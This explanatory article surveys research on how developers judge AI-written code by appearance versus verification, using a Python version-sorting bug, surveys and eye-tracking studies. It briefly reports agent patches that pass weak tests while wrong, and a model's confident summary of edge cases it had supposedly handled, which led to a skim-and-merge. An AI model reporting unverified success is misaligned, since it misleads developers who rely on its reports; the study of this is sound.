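# How developers judge AI-written code by whether it looks right, and what makes them check it

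## What is the difference between code that looks right and code that has been checked?

AI coding tools write software from a description in ordinary language or from code a developer has already started. They use a language model, a program that builds text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next, and the developer decides whether to keep the code. Developers often base this decision on appearance, such as whether the code reads well, runs without an error message, or gives the kind of result they expected. In such a plausibility judgement, the developer accepts or rejects the code by how right it looks, without evidence that would come out differently if the code were wrong. Verification means gathering evidence that tends to differ between correct and incorrect code, for example by running a well-chosen test or tracing the execution, which means following particular values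 through the program line by line.

Anyone's code can look right and be wrong, but there is some reason to expect looks to be a less reliable guide to correctness when a model wrote the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "surface plausibility" for the quality of code that reads as clean and idiomatic, whether or not it works. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, attributes this quality to the way language models work. A colleague who thinks about the problem differently will often notice a human programmer's slip or misunderstanding, whereas a model strings together probable pieces of text, so its faulty code looks as plausible as sound code. Spinellis bases this argument on how models generate code and does not measure the gap between looks and correctness.

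### How AI code reaches a developer

A completion is a suggestion that appears in the editor while the developer types. It can be anything from the rest of a line to a whole function, and the developer accepts it with a single keypress. A chat answer is a block of code with some explanation, which the developer copies into a program. A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands, and then presents a finished change. The developer sees that change as a diff, which shows the lines added, removed or altered. On a shared project, the change usually arrives as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the common codebase after review.

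According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of the developers who use AI work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots, so many use both. The form in which code arrives affects how it is checked. A developer who accepts a two-line completion was just thinking about the surrounding code, while one who opens an agent's pull request may face several files at once that they didn't watch being written, along with the agent's own report that the tests pass.

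### Ways of examining code

The easiest way to check code is to read it. Reading can mean anything from glancing at the shape of a function to tracing it fully with pencil and paper, and only careful reading counts as verification. The next easiest way is to run the code, which shows whether the program starts, finishes and prints something, and whether the output resembles what the developer had in mind.

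To write a test, a developer picks an input and writes down the output that the requirement calls for. The computer then runs the code on that input and compares the actual output with the expected one. Programmers collect tests into a suite, which most projects run automatically on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration. The errors a suite can catch depend on the inputs and expected outputs that developers choose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a suite's strength as the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject, and says that a change that passes is still a hypothesis about correctness.

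Static analysis examines code without running it. The tools include type checkers, security scanners and linters (which search for patterns that often indicate a mistake). *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of empirical studies, found that researchers used tests to judge correctness and run-time behaviour, and static analysis to judge maintainability, complexity and security weaknesses. A clean static analysis report is therefore weak evidence that a function computes the right answer.

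Finally, another person can review the change. Agarwal and colleagues note that code review, besides finding defects, spreads knowledge of the code through a team, brings newcomers in and gives the project control over what enters it. But AI code often isn't reviewed by another person. In the public pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 40.1% of those by agents were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. A developer who invokes an agent doesn't write the code but does frame the task, so they will probably miss any misunderstanding in that framing when they review the code.

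### A function that picks the newest version

Suppose a developer asks for a function that takes a list of version numbers and returns the newest. The tool answers, in the programming language Python:

```python
def newest(versions):
    return max(versions)
```

The developer tries the code on a list holding "1.2" and "1.9", and it correctly returns "1.9". On a list holding "1.9" and "1.10", it returns "1.9" again, which is wrong because versions do not work like decimals. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a widely used specification, makes each part of a version number a whole number that increases, so 1.9.0 is followed by 1.10.0 and then 1.11.0.

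The fault is in how `max()` compares text. Python compares two strings character by character and stops at the first difference. "1.9" and "1.10" both start with "1.", so the third character decides the order. Because "9" ranks higher than "1", Python treats "1.9" as greater than "1.10".

A reader will easily accept this function, because it is one line long, its name describes its job, and it seems sensible that the newest version is the largest one. To spot the fault, the reader has to ask what type of data the list contains and then recall how Python orders text. The casual run doesn't reveal the fault either, because a correct function would have given the same answer. Many other runs would also miss it. The 100 two-part versions from "0.0" to "9.9" make 4,950 pairs, and the faulty function orders every pair correctly, because single digits sort the same way as text and as numbers.

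One line exposes the fault:

```python
assert newest(["1.9", "1.10"]) == "1.10"
```

A tester can include a version number with a two-digit part and still miss the bug. The faulty function gives the right answer for "1.1" and "1.10" because Python ranks a string below any longer string that starts with it. It also gives the right answer for "1.10" and "1.11". To expose the bug, the test needs a pair whose text order differs from its numerical order, such as "1.9" and "1.10".

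The expected value also has to come from the requirement. A developer who runs the function, sees "1.9" and copies that into the test as the expected answer has written a test that passes with the fault and fails once it is fixed. Similarly, *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may share assumptions and errors, so the existence of AI-written tests is not in itself evidence that the code is correct.

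Static analysis only partly helps here. A type checker does not report the fault, because Python allows programs to compare strings. Astral's *sys-version-cmp-str3 (YTT103)* documents a linter rule against a similar fault, comparing Python's own version string, `sys.version`, with text such as "3.9". The rule covers only that variable, so it would not flag `max(versions)`.

Adding one argument fixes the function. The `packaging` library, documented in PyPA's *Version Handling*, turns each string into a version object that compares correctly, so `max(versions, key=Version)` returns "1.10". The shorter, incorrect code may well look better to a reader in a hurry.

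People made this mistake long before AI tools did. In March 2020, PedanticHacker (2020) reported to Python's bug tracker that the language ranked "3.10.2" below "3.8.2", and predicted that working version checks would break once Python reached 3.10. Guido van Rossum (2020), Python's creator, closed the report as "not a bug", saying that the advice for over a decade had been to parse versions and compare the numbers. In an Ubuntu bug report, *The latest version bump from 2.9 to 2.10 breaks version checking*, Rodrigues describes how this mistake stopped packages from building after a library moved from 2.9 to 2.10. Faults like this can go unnoticed in working software for years, until part of the version number reaches two digits.

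### What a look or a test is worth

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs they accept, and their false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. When the code comes from an AI system, accepting wrong output is called overreliance and rejecting correct output is called underreliance. Both rates are needed to describe a reviewer, because one who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but also rejects all the correct code.

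As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that 95% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones look right. Then 900 outputs look right, of which 760 are right and 140 are wrong. A developer who accepts only outputs that look right lowers the risk of accepting a wrong one from 20% to about 16%.

If developers instead run a test that 98% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones pass, then 784 of 800 right outputs and 40 of 200 wrong ones will pass. About 5% of the outputs that pass will be wrong.

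In general, if w is the share of wrong outputs at the start, A the false acceptance rate and R the false rejection rate, the share of wrong code among what a person accepts is

w × A ÷ (w × A + (1 − w) × (1 − R)).

The ratio of A to 1 − R depends only on the check, and compares how often wrong code passes with how often right code does. It is 0.70 to 0.95, or about 0.74, for the look and 0.20 to 0.98, or about 0.20, for the test. Multiplying the starting odds of wrong to right code by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the run on "1.2" and "1.9" has a ratio of exactly 1 for the version fault.

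That same run does rule out other faults, such as a function that crashes or returns the oldest version. So plausibility and verification are both matters of degree. A clean run is weak evidence that code is correct, because much wrong code runs cleanly. A plot with the expected shape is usually somewhat better evidence, since it rules out an empty chart or a curve that slopes the wrong way, but a conversion error that shifts every value by 3% would barely change how the plot looks.

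The share of code that is wrong before checking matters as much as the check. In the table, only that share changes, and the two invented checks stay the same.

| Wrong at the start | Wrong among those that look right | Wrong among those that pass the test | Right among those that look wrong | Right among those that fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 89% | 55% |
| 20% | 16% | 4.9% | 40% | 9% |
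| 50% | 42% | 17% | 14% | 2% |

When errors are rare, most of the code a careful reader objects to is correct, and even a failing test is about as likely to be a false alarm as a real error. A developer with a very reliable tool will therefore waste a lot of effort on checking. Whether that justifies checking less depends on how much harm the remaining errors could do.

Testing code after looking it over helps to the extent that the two checks miss different errors. In the case where 20% of outputs were wrong at the start, only 3.6% of those that passed both checks would be wrong if the checks erred independently. If whatever misled the reader also shaped the test, testing would add less, possibly nothing.

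Real test suites can be much weaker than the invented one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. Researchers score coding agents on it by running the tests that each project's developers wrote for the original human fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened those tests in two stages. They first added tests for affected lines that no existing test reached. They then had a language model write patches that passed every test but were subtly wrong, and added tests to reject them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

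A task involving Django, a framework for building websites, follows the same pattern as the version example. The code had to put a database password into an environment variable, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert the password to text. They passed the original test, which used the password "secret", but failed when the password was a whole number.

The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that were wrong, which corresponds to the 5% in the calculation above. It is not a false acceptance rate, but the same figures give a rough estimate of one. Thirty agents on 500 tasks make 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, and the new tests rejected no correct patch, then 6,143 attempts were wrong and the original tests passed 2,184 of them, about 36%. The second assumption is less certain than the first. Yu and colleagues tried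 to avoid rejecting correct patches by loosening any test that required incidental details of the human solution, but they relied on language models for much of the judging.

Test suites in ordinary projects have the same gaps. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, a 2026 study of open-source projects, found that code from GPT-4o passed 124 of the 143 test suites run on it. The researchers concluded that a high pass rate does not guarantee correct code, because a failed bug fix can go unnoticed when the suite has no test for the bug.

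Researchers who study automation have names for two ways people come to check too little. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than one's own evidence or judgement, as when a developer half remembers that text sorts oddly but keeps the function because the tool wrote it. A plausibility judgement need not involve either, since a throwaway script may need only a quick look.

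### How the kinds of evidence rank

Studies of how developers handle AI code measure different things, some of which are much more directly related to the false acceptance rate than others.

The first measure is how many faults people catch. Researchers give participants code that the researchers already know to be correct or faulty, often with planted faults, and record what each person accepts and rejects. Only this design measures both how often people accept faulty code and how often they reject correct code. These studies are usually unrealistic, because participants work on short tasks in unfamiliar code and their mistakes have no consequences.

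Observed behaviour ranks second. It covers whether someone ran a test before accepting the suggestion, opened the diff or edited the code. Logs and screen recordings can capture this in real work, but they show only that a check took place, not whether it could have found anything. For example, a developer who tried all 4,950 pairs of single-digit versions would look diligent in a log even if none of those pairs could reveal a bug.

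Proxy measures rank below that. They measure checking indirectly, without counting faults, and include reading time, eye movements across the screen, and the number of comments on a pull request. A long reading time may reflect care or confusion. Proxies from project records can also change with the researcher's definitions. Agarwal and colleagues found that the rate of independent review was higher for agents' pull requests than for humans' when they counted the developer who invoked the agent as a reviewer, and lower when they counted that developer as the author.

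Self-reports are the weakest evidence of whether developers checked code, although they are often the only source for people's reasons. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents chose the statement that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. The survey's summary includes them among the 87% with some level of trust in AI output. Both a developer who tests every line and one who finds most code easy to verify at a glance could have chosen that statement.

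## How do developers decide that AI code is good enough?

Most developers say they judge AI code by running it and looking at the result. Fewer say they read it closely, and fewer still mention tests or a colleague's review. Running code can be verification or a judgement of whether it looks right, depending on what the developer compares the result with. Surveys often record both as running the code, so their figures can't show how often the run could have exposed a fault.

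### Early studies of Copilot and spreadsheets

One of the early accounts is *Grounded Copilot* (2023), in which Barke, James and Polikarpova identified several ways programmers checked suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code in the editor. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) lists these as examining the code, running or testing it, relying on the editor's static analysis, looking up documentation, and "pattern matching". Pattern matching means comparing the suggestion with the code the programmer expected to see, which is close to judging whether the code looks right.

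Barke and colleagues called all of these "validation", which they defined as any behaviour intended to make the user more confident that the code matches their intent. By this definition, a glance that leaves the programmer more confident counts as validation even if it would not have caught wrong code.

The programmers checked differently depending on what they wanted from the tool. Sometimes they already had the code in mind and Copilot saved them typing, which Barke and colleagues called acceleration. At other times they were exploring, looking for an approach or an unfamiliar library. A glance is probably more reliable during acceleration, because the programmer can compare the suggestion with the code they had in mind. It fails when that code is also wrong. For example, a programmer who would have written `max(versions)` themselves will recognise the suggestion and accept it.

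*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) modelled how developers spent their time during Copilot sessions. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), the study found that a substantial share went on verifying suggestions rather than writing code. Time is only a proxy measure, though.

Many people who write formulas or scripts for their work aren't software developers, and they often check by looking over the results. Studies disagree about how well this works. GridBook lets people write spreadsheet formulas in ordinary language. Its builders, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues (2022), reported that inspecting data by eye could make people overconfident in incorrect results, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Gu and colleagues (2024) observed 22 professional analysts checking AI-written data analyses and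 reported that the same habit worked as a check. Those analysts began with what the code did and turned to the data once something looked off. Both findings are believable, because a glance at a table will expose an empty column or a date in the wrong century but won't reveal that a total leaves out one row.

### Scientists who program

In July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers who write code for their work, most of them at US universities. They asked each respondent to recall one specific task they had used an AI tool for and to explain how they decided the output was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 had enough detail to classify. The respondents had a median of six years' programming experience, and 61.7% named ChatGPT as their main tool.

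Respondents mentioned running the code in 52.8% of accounts. They also inspected its output (22.5%), read the code (19.4%), looked at a plot it produced (16.2%) or drew on domain knowledge or intuition (11.1%). They mentioned automated tests in 2.8% of accounts and review by another person in 2.0%. They described a single kind of check in 49.2% of accounts.

O'Brien and colleagues classified "I tested it" as running the code, and counted automated tests only where the person clearly described them. They relied only on what people wrote, so the 52.8% excludes someone who mentioned looking at a plot but not running the code that drew it. The researchers therefore treat the counts as lower bounds, though they note that some respondents may have exaggerated how carefully they checked.

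One way to sort checks is by whether they use anything independent of the exchange between the person and the AI tool. A reference implementation, a hand calculation or another reviewer is independent, while running the code, looking at the output or asking the same tool for an explanation is not. On a generous count, the independent checks are documentation or published work (45 accounts), a known result (38), automated tests (14), another person (10), a hand calculation (6) and a different AI tool (2). Some accounts may mention more than one of these, so at most 115 of the 506 accounts (23%) include an independent check.

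Some of the other respondents may still have compared the output with an answer they knew, since a phrase like "I ran it" doesn't rule this out. A few said explicitly that they did, including one who made two small data files whose answers were easy to work out and ran the code on those. Others wrote of "eyeballing the result" without saying what they looked for.

How people checked also varied with the task. Of the 88 who wanted help with debugging, 31 reported only running the code, typically to see whether the original error had gone. An error message can disappear because the code now works or because the change altered something it should have left alone, and O'Brien and colleagues could not tell which. Of the 59 people doing mathematical or scientific computing, only 7 relied solely on running the code. Others compared the output with textbook examples or quantities they had computed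 by hand.

For plots, 56 of 100 people inspected the graph, and one called the result "literally visually validated". Checking by eye is reasonable if the request was for thicker lines or different colours, because those changes are visible in the graph. But a plot can look fine even if the code dropped some of the data before drawing it.

The respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in evaluating the tool's output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between this rating and the kind of check a person reported. The rating also had almost no correlation with the number of checks (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It did tend to be higher among people who were more confident in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task unaided (0.30).

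Trust in the tool may be partly replacing checking, or short written accounts may be too coarse to reveal an existing link. O'Brien and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and they advise against treating someone's confidence as a sign of how they checked. They also do not conclude that the researchers they studied check too little, since a quick look may be enough for some tasks.

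Most of these researchers were not yet using agents that run code and fix errors by themselves. These agents will present fewer programs that crash, so code that runs without errors when the developer tries it will be weaker evidence that the code is correct than it was in 2025.

### Professional developers

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 users of AI coding tools in Bangladesh, about three-quarters of them software engineers, and observed 14 developers at work. In the survey, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away.

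All but one of the respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 78.5% said this had happened more than once or twice. A single bug in years of work is enough to put a developer in the 99.1%. That figure doesn't show how often developers accept wrong code, because it leaves out how much wrong code they saw and how much of it they rejected. Both figures also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

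People who said they read carefully were much less likely to say they accept code because it "looks right" (rank correlation −0.68, where −1 would mean that respondents' order on one question was exactly reversed on the other). They also reported accepting buggy code less often (−0.53), while people who went by looks reported accepting it more often (0.66).

The −0.68 correlation is less impressive than it seems, because the two questions are nearly opposites. Someone who claims to read every line is unlikely to also say they judge code by how it looks. The link with bugs is more informative, but each developer supplied both answers, and people who think of themselves as careful may describe all their habits favourably. Latif and colleagues raise general conscientiousness as a partial explanation. Developers on simpler projects might also have more time to read and fewer bugs to miss. The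 correlations are consistent with careful reading preventing bugs, but they can't prove that it does.

In the observed sessions, each developer spent 45 to 60 minutes building a small web application with their own tools. Three of them, each with about two years' experience, read every generated file before running anything. Two juniors checked the application almost entirely by using the finished interface and did not read the source code. Midway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. Developers who had written or deliberately read the relevant code found it quickly, and so did two whose teams had set up the agent to follow a structure they already knew. The two juniors failed to find it.

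Latif and colleagues do not report how many faults the developers caught, so the sessions are evidence only of how the developers behaved. They give examples of faults that a working demonstration had not exposed. In one, the two halves of an application no longer used the same format for the data they exchanged. In another, a fix had disabled the checks on user input without warning.

Developers sometimes accept code for reasons other than how it looks. One junior developer doubted some output but kept it to avoid wasting the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), and planned to fix any bugs later. A survey respondent merged a change after a skim because the model's explanation was confident and included a tidy summary of the edge cases it had supposedly handled.

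Larger surveys cover attitudes more than checking. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, most of them software engineers, in October 2025. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in finding that developers check too little. It reports that 96% do not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct. That figure includes people who somewhat agree that they trust it, and excludes only the 4% who "completely agree".

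Sonar also reports that 48% of developers always check AI code before committing it (recording it in the project's history). This figure again counts only those who completely agreed with the statement, and another 27% somewhat agreed. In *The AI trust gap*, Okuneva, a product marketing manager at Sonar, suggests that teams may be becoming less careful. The figures also allow a milder reading, because "always" is a strict standard and the statement does not define a check. A developer who glances at every change could completely agree with it, while one who tests everything except trivial edits might not.

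In Sonar's survey, 95% of respondents said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. Most (61%) also agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, though a developer who knows this can still miss it in a particular function.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, with 30,903 responses, also shows wide use and limited trust. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the training company Ardan Labs, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work. Only 6.6% trust AI output for many tasks, including important decisions. In the 2025 survey, according to ADTmag (2026), 66% complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Developers who make that complaint have noticed a fault, so the figure is partly evidence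 of successful checking. Neither survey used a random sample, and Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the questionnaire.

The low trust in these surveys makes it unlikely that most professionals accept AI code without thinking about it. A 2025 field experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The slowdown alone does not show that they were checking the code carefully, because unhelpful suggestions or time spent writing prompts could also have caused it.

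### Students and junior developers

Some junior developers say they use AI only where they can verify its work. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They found that participants decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result, more than by deadlines or task difficulty. One participant used it only for things they already knew how to do, so that they could judge the output. Another would not trust it to configure cloud services that they didn't know how to configure themselves.

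If juniors follow this rule, the people who know the least also delegate the least to AI, and they don't judge code by whether it looks right by default. Bastos and Ribeiro describe one participant who broke it on a financial project by letting AI implement a business rule they hadn't mastered. The client noticed the resulting error, and the team had to roll back operations.

Other answers from the same interviews fit the rule less well. Most participants said AI let them do things such as finish tasks in languages they had not mastered or integrate libraries they had never used, where they would be least able to judge the result. Nearly all also said AI makes developers dependent, but nearly all denied that this applied to themselves. The rule may be closer to how they want to work than to how they do work. Developers who are able to check code also may not check it before accepting it.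 One participant accepts simple code on trust and tests it later.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) used surveys and group discussions to follow 43 software engineering students in Canada through a semester-long team project. Some students said they stopped verifying what the AI produced and got stuck on bugs in a codebase they didn't understand. They often turned to the AI again to fix the bugs, which made them rely on it more. They had started with unfamiliar technologies, short deadlines and encouragement to use AI.

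Other students kept using their own judgement, or started using it again during the course. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain what it had produced. Cassee and colleagues did not count how many students were in each group, and some students moved between the two.

The students' direct answers were not always reliable. They repeatedly denied that AI had made architectural decisions for them, yet one had used it to find out which files a working backend needed and what to put in them. The loss of judgement was evident only when students described their work in their own words, not in their answers to the multiple-choice survey questions. Large surveys such as Sonar's rely on multiple-choice questions, so they could miss the same loss among professionals.

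Complete beginners have fewer ways to judge generated code. O'Brien and colleagues cite Prather and colleagues (2023), who observed beginners accepting such code without validating it, and Zi and colleagues, who found that novices struggled to understand it even when it was correct. Someone who can't follow the code can't check it well by reading it, so they have to rely on whether the program appears to work.

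### Which appearances each group goes by

Latif and colleagues asked about methods of checking as well as about reading, which allows a comparison with the scientists.

| Way of checking | Researchers describing one task (O'Brien and colleagues) | Users in Bangladesh choosing from a list (Latif and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | 73.3% |
| Reading it or tracing its logic | 19.4% | 66.4% |
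| Automated or unit tests | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% | 20.7% |

The checks rank in the same order in both columns, but the percentages are far apart. Much of that difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. A list reminds people of checks they might not have thought to write down, and it makes those checks easy to claim. When O'Brien and colleagues asked about programming practice in general, 28.7% of the researchers reported regularly using unit tests and 33.6% reported regularly using code review. Compared with the shares from Bangladesh, the one for unit tests is similar and the one for code review is much higher. The researchers may not apply these practices to AI code, but the table is poor evidence that professionals test much more than scientists do.

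The two studies also differ on experience. O'Brien and colleagues found that people with more years of programming reported much the same checks as people with fewer. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 21 of the 41 respondents with at least eight years' experience said they read every line, compared with 8 of the 72 with less. The results don't necessarily conflict, since O'Brien and colleagues recorded whether people mentioned reading the code, not how thoroughly they read it. But claims to read every line are self-reports, and eye-tracking studies are a better way to find out what developers look at.

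Scientists usually accept code if it runs and the output looks reasonable, though stricter checks are more common in mathematical work. Professional developers also rely heavily on running the code, but more of them say they read it as well. Only about a third of the respondents in Bangladesh admitted to accepting code because it looks right or to inspecting it less when the answer sounds confident. These self-reports suggest that judging code by its appearance is a common lapse among professionals but not their default, and that it is least usual among the most experienced. Among students and juniors, familiarity with the technology seems to matter most. Those who know roughly what the code should look like can compare it with that, while those who don't tend to go by whether the application seems to work.

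## What do eye-tracking studies show about how AI code is read?

Eye trackers can show whether developers look at AI code as closely as they say they do. How closely they look depends on the task. Reviewers spend longer on code labeled as AI-written, but people building a program tend to look at the code less when the AI tool writes more of it. Very few studies have also counted the faults people caught, so most of this evidence measures checking only indirectly.

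### What an eye tracker measures

An eye tracker, often a thin bar below the screen, records where the eyes are pointing, between 60 and 1,000 times a second depending on the model. Researchers divide the recording into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of about a fifth of a second or more, when the reader takes in what is at one spot. A saccade is the quick jump between fixations, when the reader takes in almost nothing. Researchers also mark areas of interest on the screen, such as a function or its tests, and add up the fixation time in each. A gaze path lists the fixations in order, so it can show whether someone read from top to bottom or kept going back to a comment.

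*EyeLayer* (2026) explains that researchers treat fixations as a sign of mental effort because of work on how people read prose, especially that of the psychologists Just and Carpenter. But effort has many causes, and a long fixation can mean that a line is untidy. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers made more and longer fixations on Java code after researchers had worsened its readability, organisation or stated source. Within the altered code, they looked most at misused capital letters and declarations.

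Gaze data also can't show what a person concluded. Someone could look at `return max(versions)` for a minute and still miss the fault, because nothing on the screen reveals it.

Saccade length is even harder to interpret, because two studies interpret short saccades differently. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) treat them as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) expected them from people who distrust the code, because distrust would make their search less efficient.

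### The same code with and without an AI label

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations, who had worked in the industry for an average of seven years. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, because it came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

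In two of the four files, a false label attributed one or two segments to CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. The label gave a date and the prompt the tool had supposedly received, and the editor highlighted each labeled segment. Each segment was labeled for some reviewers but not for others, so the code could not explain a difference in how long the two groups looked at it.

Reviewers fixated longer on the labelled code. Converted to a percentage, the researchers' statistical model gives an increase of about 39% for a typical segment, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 75%. The effect was negligible for very short segments. For six lines with nested conditions, which took about 15 seconds to read, the label added about 5 seconds (33%). For a more complex segment of 25 lines, it added 15 seconds (60%).

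The label did not change saccade length, which differed by only two or three pixels in most segments. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, even though many said they had been more careful. That conclusion depends on saccade length being a good measure of thoroughness, but someone who reads a function twice takes twice as long and makes saccades of the same length. Bertram and colleagues also found that saccades averaged about 100 pixels whatever the label, so saccade length may depend more on the code's layout than on the reader's care.

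The mention of AI may not account for all of the extra time, because the labelled segments were also highlighted and shown with a prompt. Of the fourteen reviewers who said they used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven as documentation, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which is closer to verification than reading the code alone. Comparing the two can reveal code that does something other than what the developer asked for, but not a mistake in the request itself.

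Twenty of the 32 reviewers said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on which mistakes they expected from AI. Reviewers who trusted AI more focused on style and consistency, and those who trusted it less focused on logic. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished the two groups of 20 and 12.

The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score whether reviewers found them, and told reviewers that their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore shows that a label changes how long people look at code, but not whether it makes them less likely to accept wrong code.

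Bertram and colleagues did measure decisions, in a much smaller experiment that predates Copilot. Ten students each reviewed six patches (small changes that fix a bug) for a Java library that draws charts. An automated repair tool had produced two of the patches and people had written four, but the researchers randomly labelled three as machine-written and three as human-written. Students spent almost the same time on both, 348 seconds for patches labelled machine-written and 350 for those labelled human-written. They spent more of that time on the code when told that a person had written the patch, and more on the tests when told that a tool had. This shift makes sense because automated repair tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without properly fixing the bug.

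The shift in gaze did not lead to a statistically significant change in acceptance or accuracy. Students accepted 60% of the machine-labelled patches and 52% of the human-labelled ones, and their accuracy was 65% and 60%, respectively. However, sixty reviews are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Labels that have nothing to do with AI can also change how people look at code. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, had 37 students review patches labelled as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or junior developer. Compared with low-priority patches, the students spent a different amount of time on high-priority ones, put more visual effort into them and rated them as better code, but were no more or less likely to accept them. They did not report that priority had influenced them. Part of the paper seems to describe a different experiment, which is a reason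 to be cautious about its details.

A label saying who wrote the code does sometimes change a reviewer's decision. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, combined eye tracking with brain imaging and found that reviewers treated code of the same quality differently depending on its apparent author. According to Alebachew and Brown (2024), in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review*, participants were more likely to reject a change if they believed an automated tool had made it. Some justified this by calling the code too complex, although a person had written it. Reviewers with this bias will reject more correct code.

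### Telling people that Copilot wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, come closest to measuring both gaze and faults. They chose prompts that led Copilot to write faulty code for three small Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. They gave 28 people, most of them students, 20 minutes per program to validate and repair the code. They told half the participants that Copilot had written it and the other half nothing about its origin. Everyone could use Copilot while working.

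| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.04 |
| Total fixation time per task | 254 s | 207 s | 0.05 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.49 s | 0.44 s | 0.09 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Searches and jumps through the code, per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.09 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if telling people had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, but Tang and colleagues also count values up to 0.10 as "partially significant". With this many comparisons, some differences at that level will probably be due to chance. The result for repairs is stronger. The informed group did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

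It is less clear why they did better. They may have looked harder because they expected mistakes, which is Tang and colleagues' interpretation. But they also used Copilot nearly twice as often, and it may have supplied some of the repairs. The gaze data do not show which explanation is right. Tang and colleagues say that informed participants concentrated more on the prompts, which appeared in the programs as comments. Yet they also report that this group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments, which would mean that the group concentrated less on the prompts.

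Participants could also notice a fault and fail to fix it, so whether they repaired a bug is an imperfect measure of whether they would reject wrong code. Because all the code they had to repair was faulty, the experiment can't show whether telling people about Copilot also makes them distrust correct code.

Eleven of the 14 people in the uninformed group said afterwards that they had not realised AI had written the code. Across both groups, 11 of the 28 participants praised its style and readability, and some rated it above human code in this respect, although it was full of bugs. They were responding to its surface plausibility, but some faults were obvious. Copilot had given the lion in the zoo program feathers, and participants called such errors "ridiculous". Newer models rarely make mistakes this crude. Their remaining faults are harder to see, so a warning that AI wrote the code may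 now help less.

### Looking at code while building something

The participants' task in these experiments was to examine code. When people write a program with an AI tool, their goal is a working program, and they seem to give the code less attention.

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) asked 21 students to program a text version of Minesweeper, partly with Copilot and partly with a human partner. Eye-tracking data was usable for 15 of them. With Copilot, they looked at each token (a name, number or symbol in the code) for a total of 585 milliseconds, compared with 696 when they typed and their human partner watched, and 664 when the roles were reversed. They also made fewer fixations per token with Copilot.

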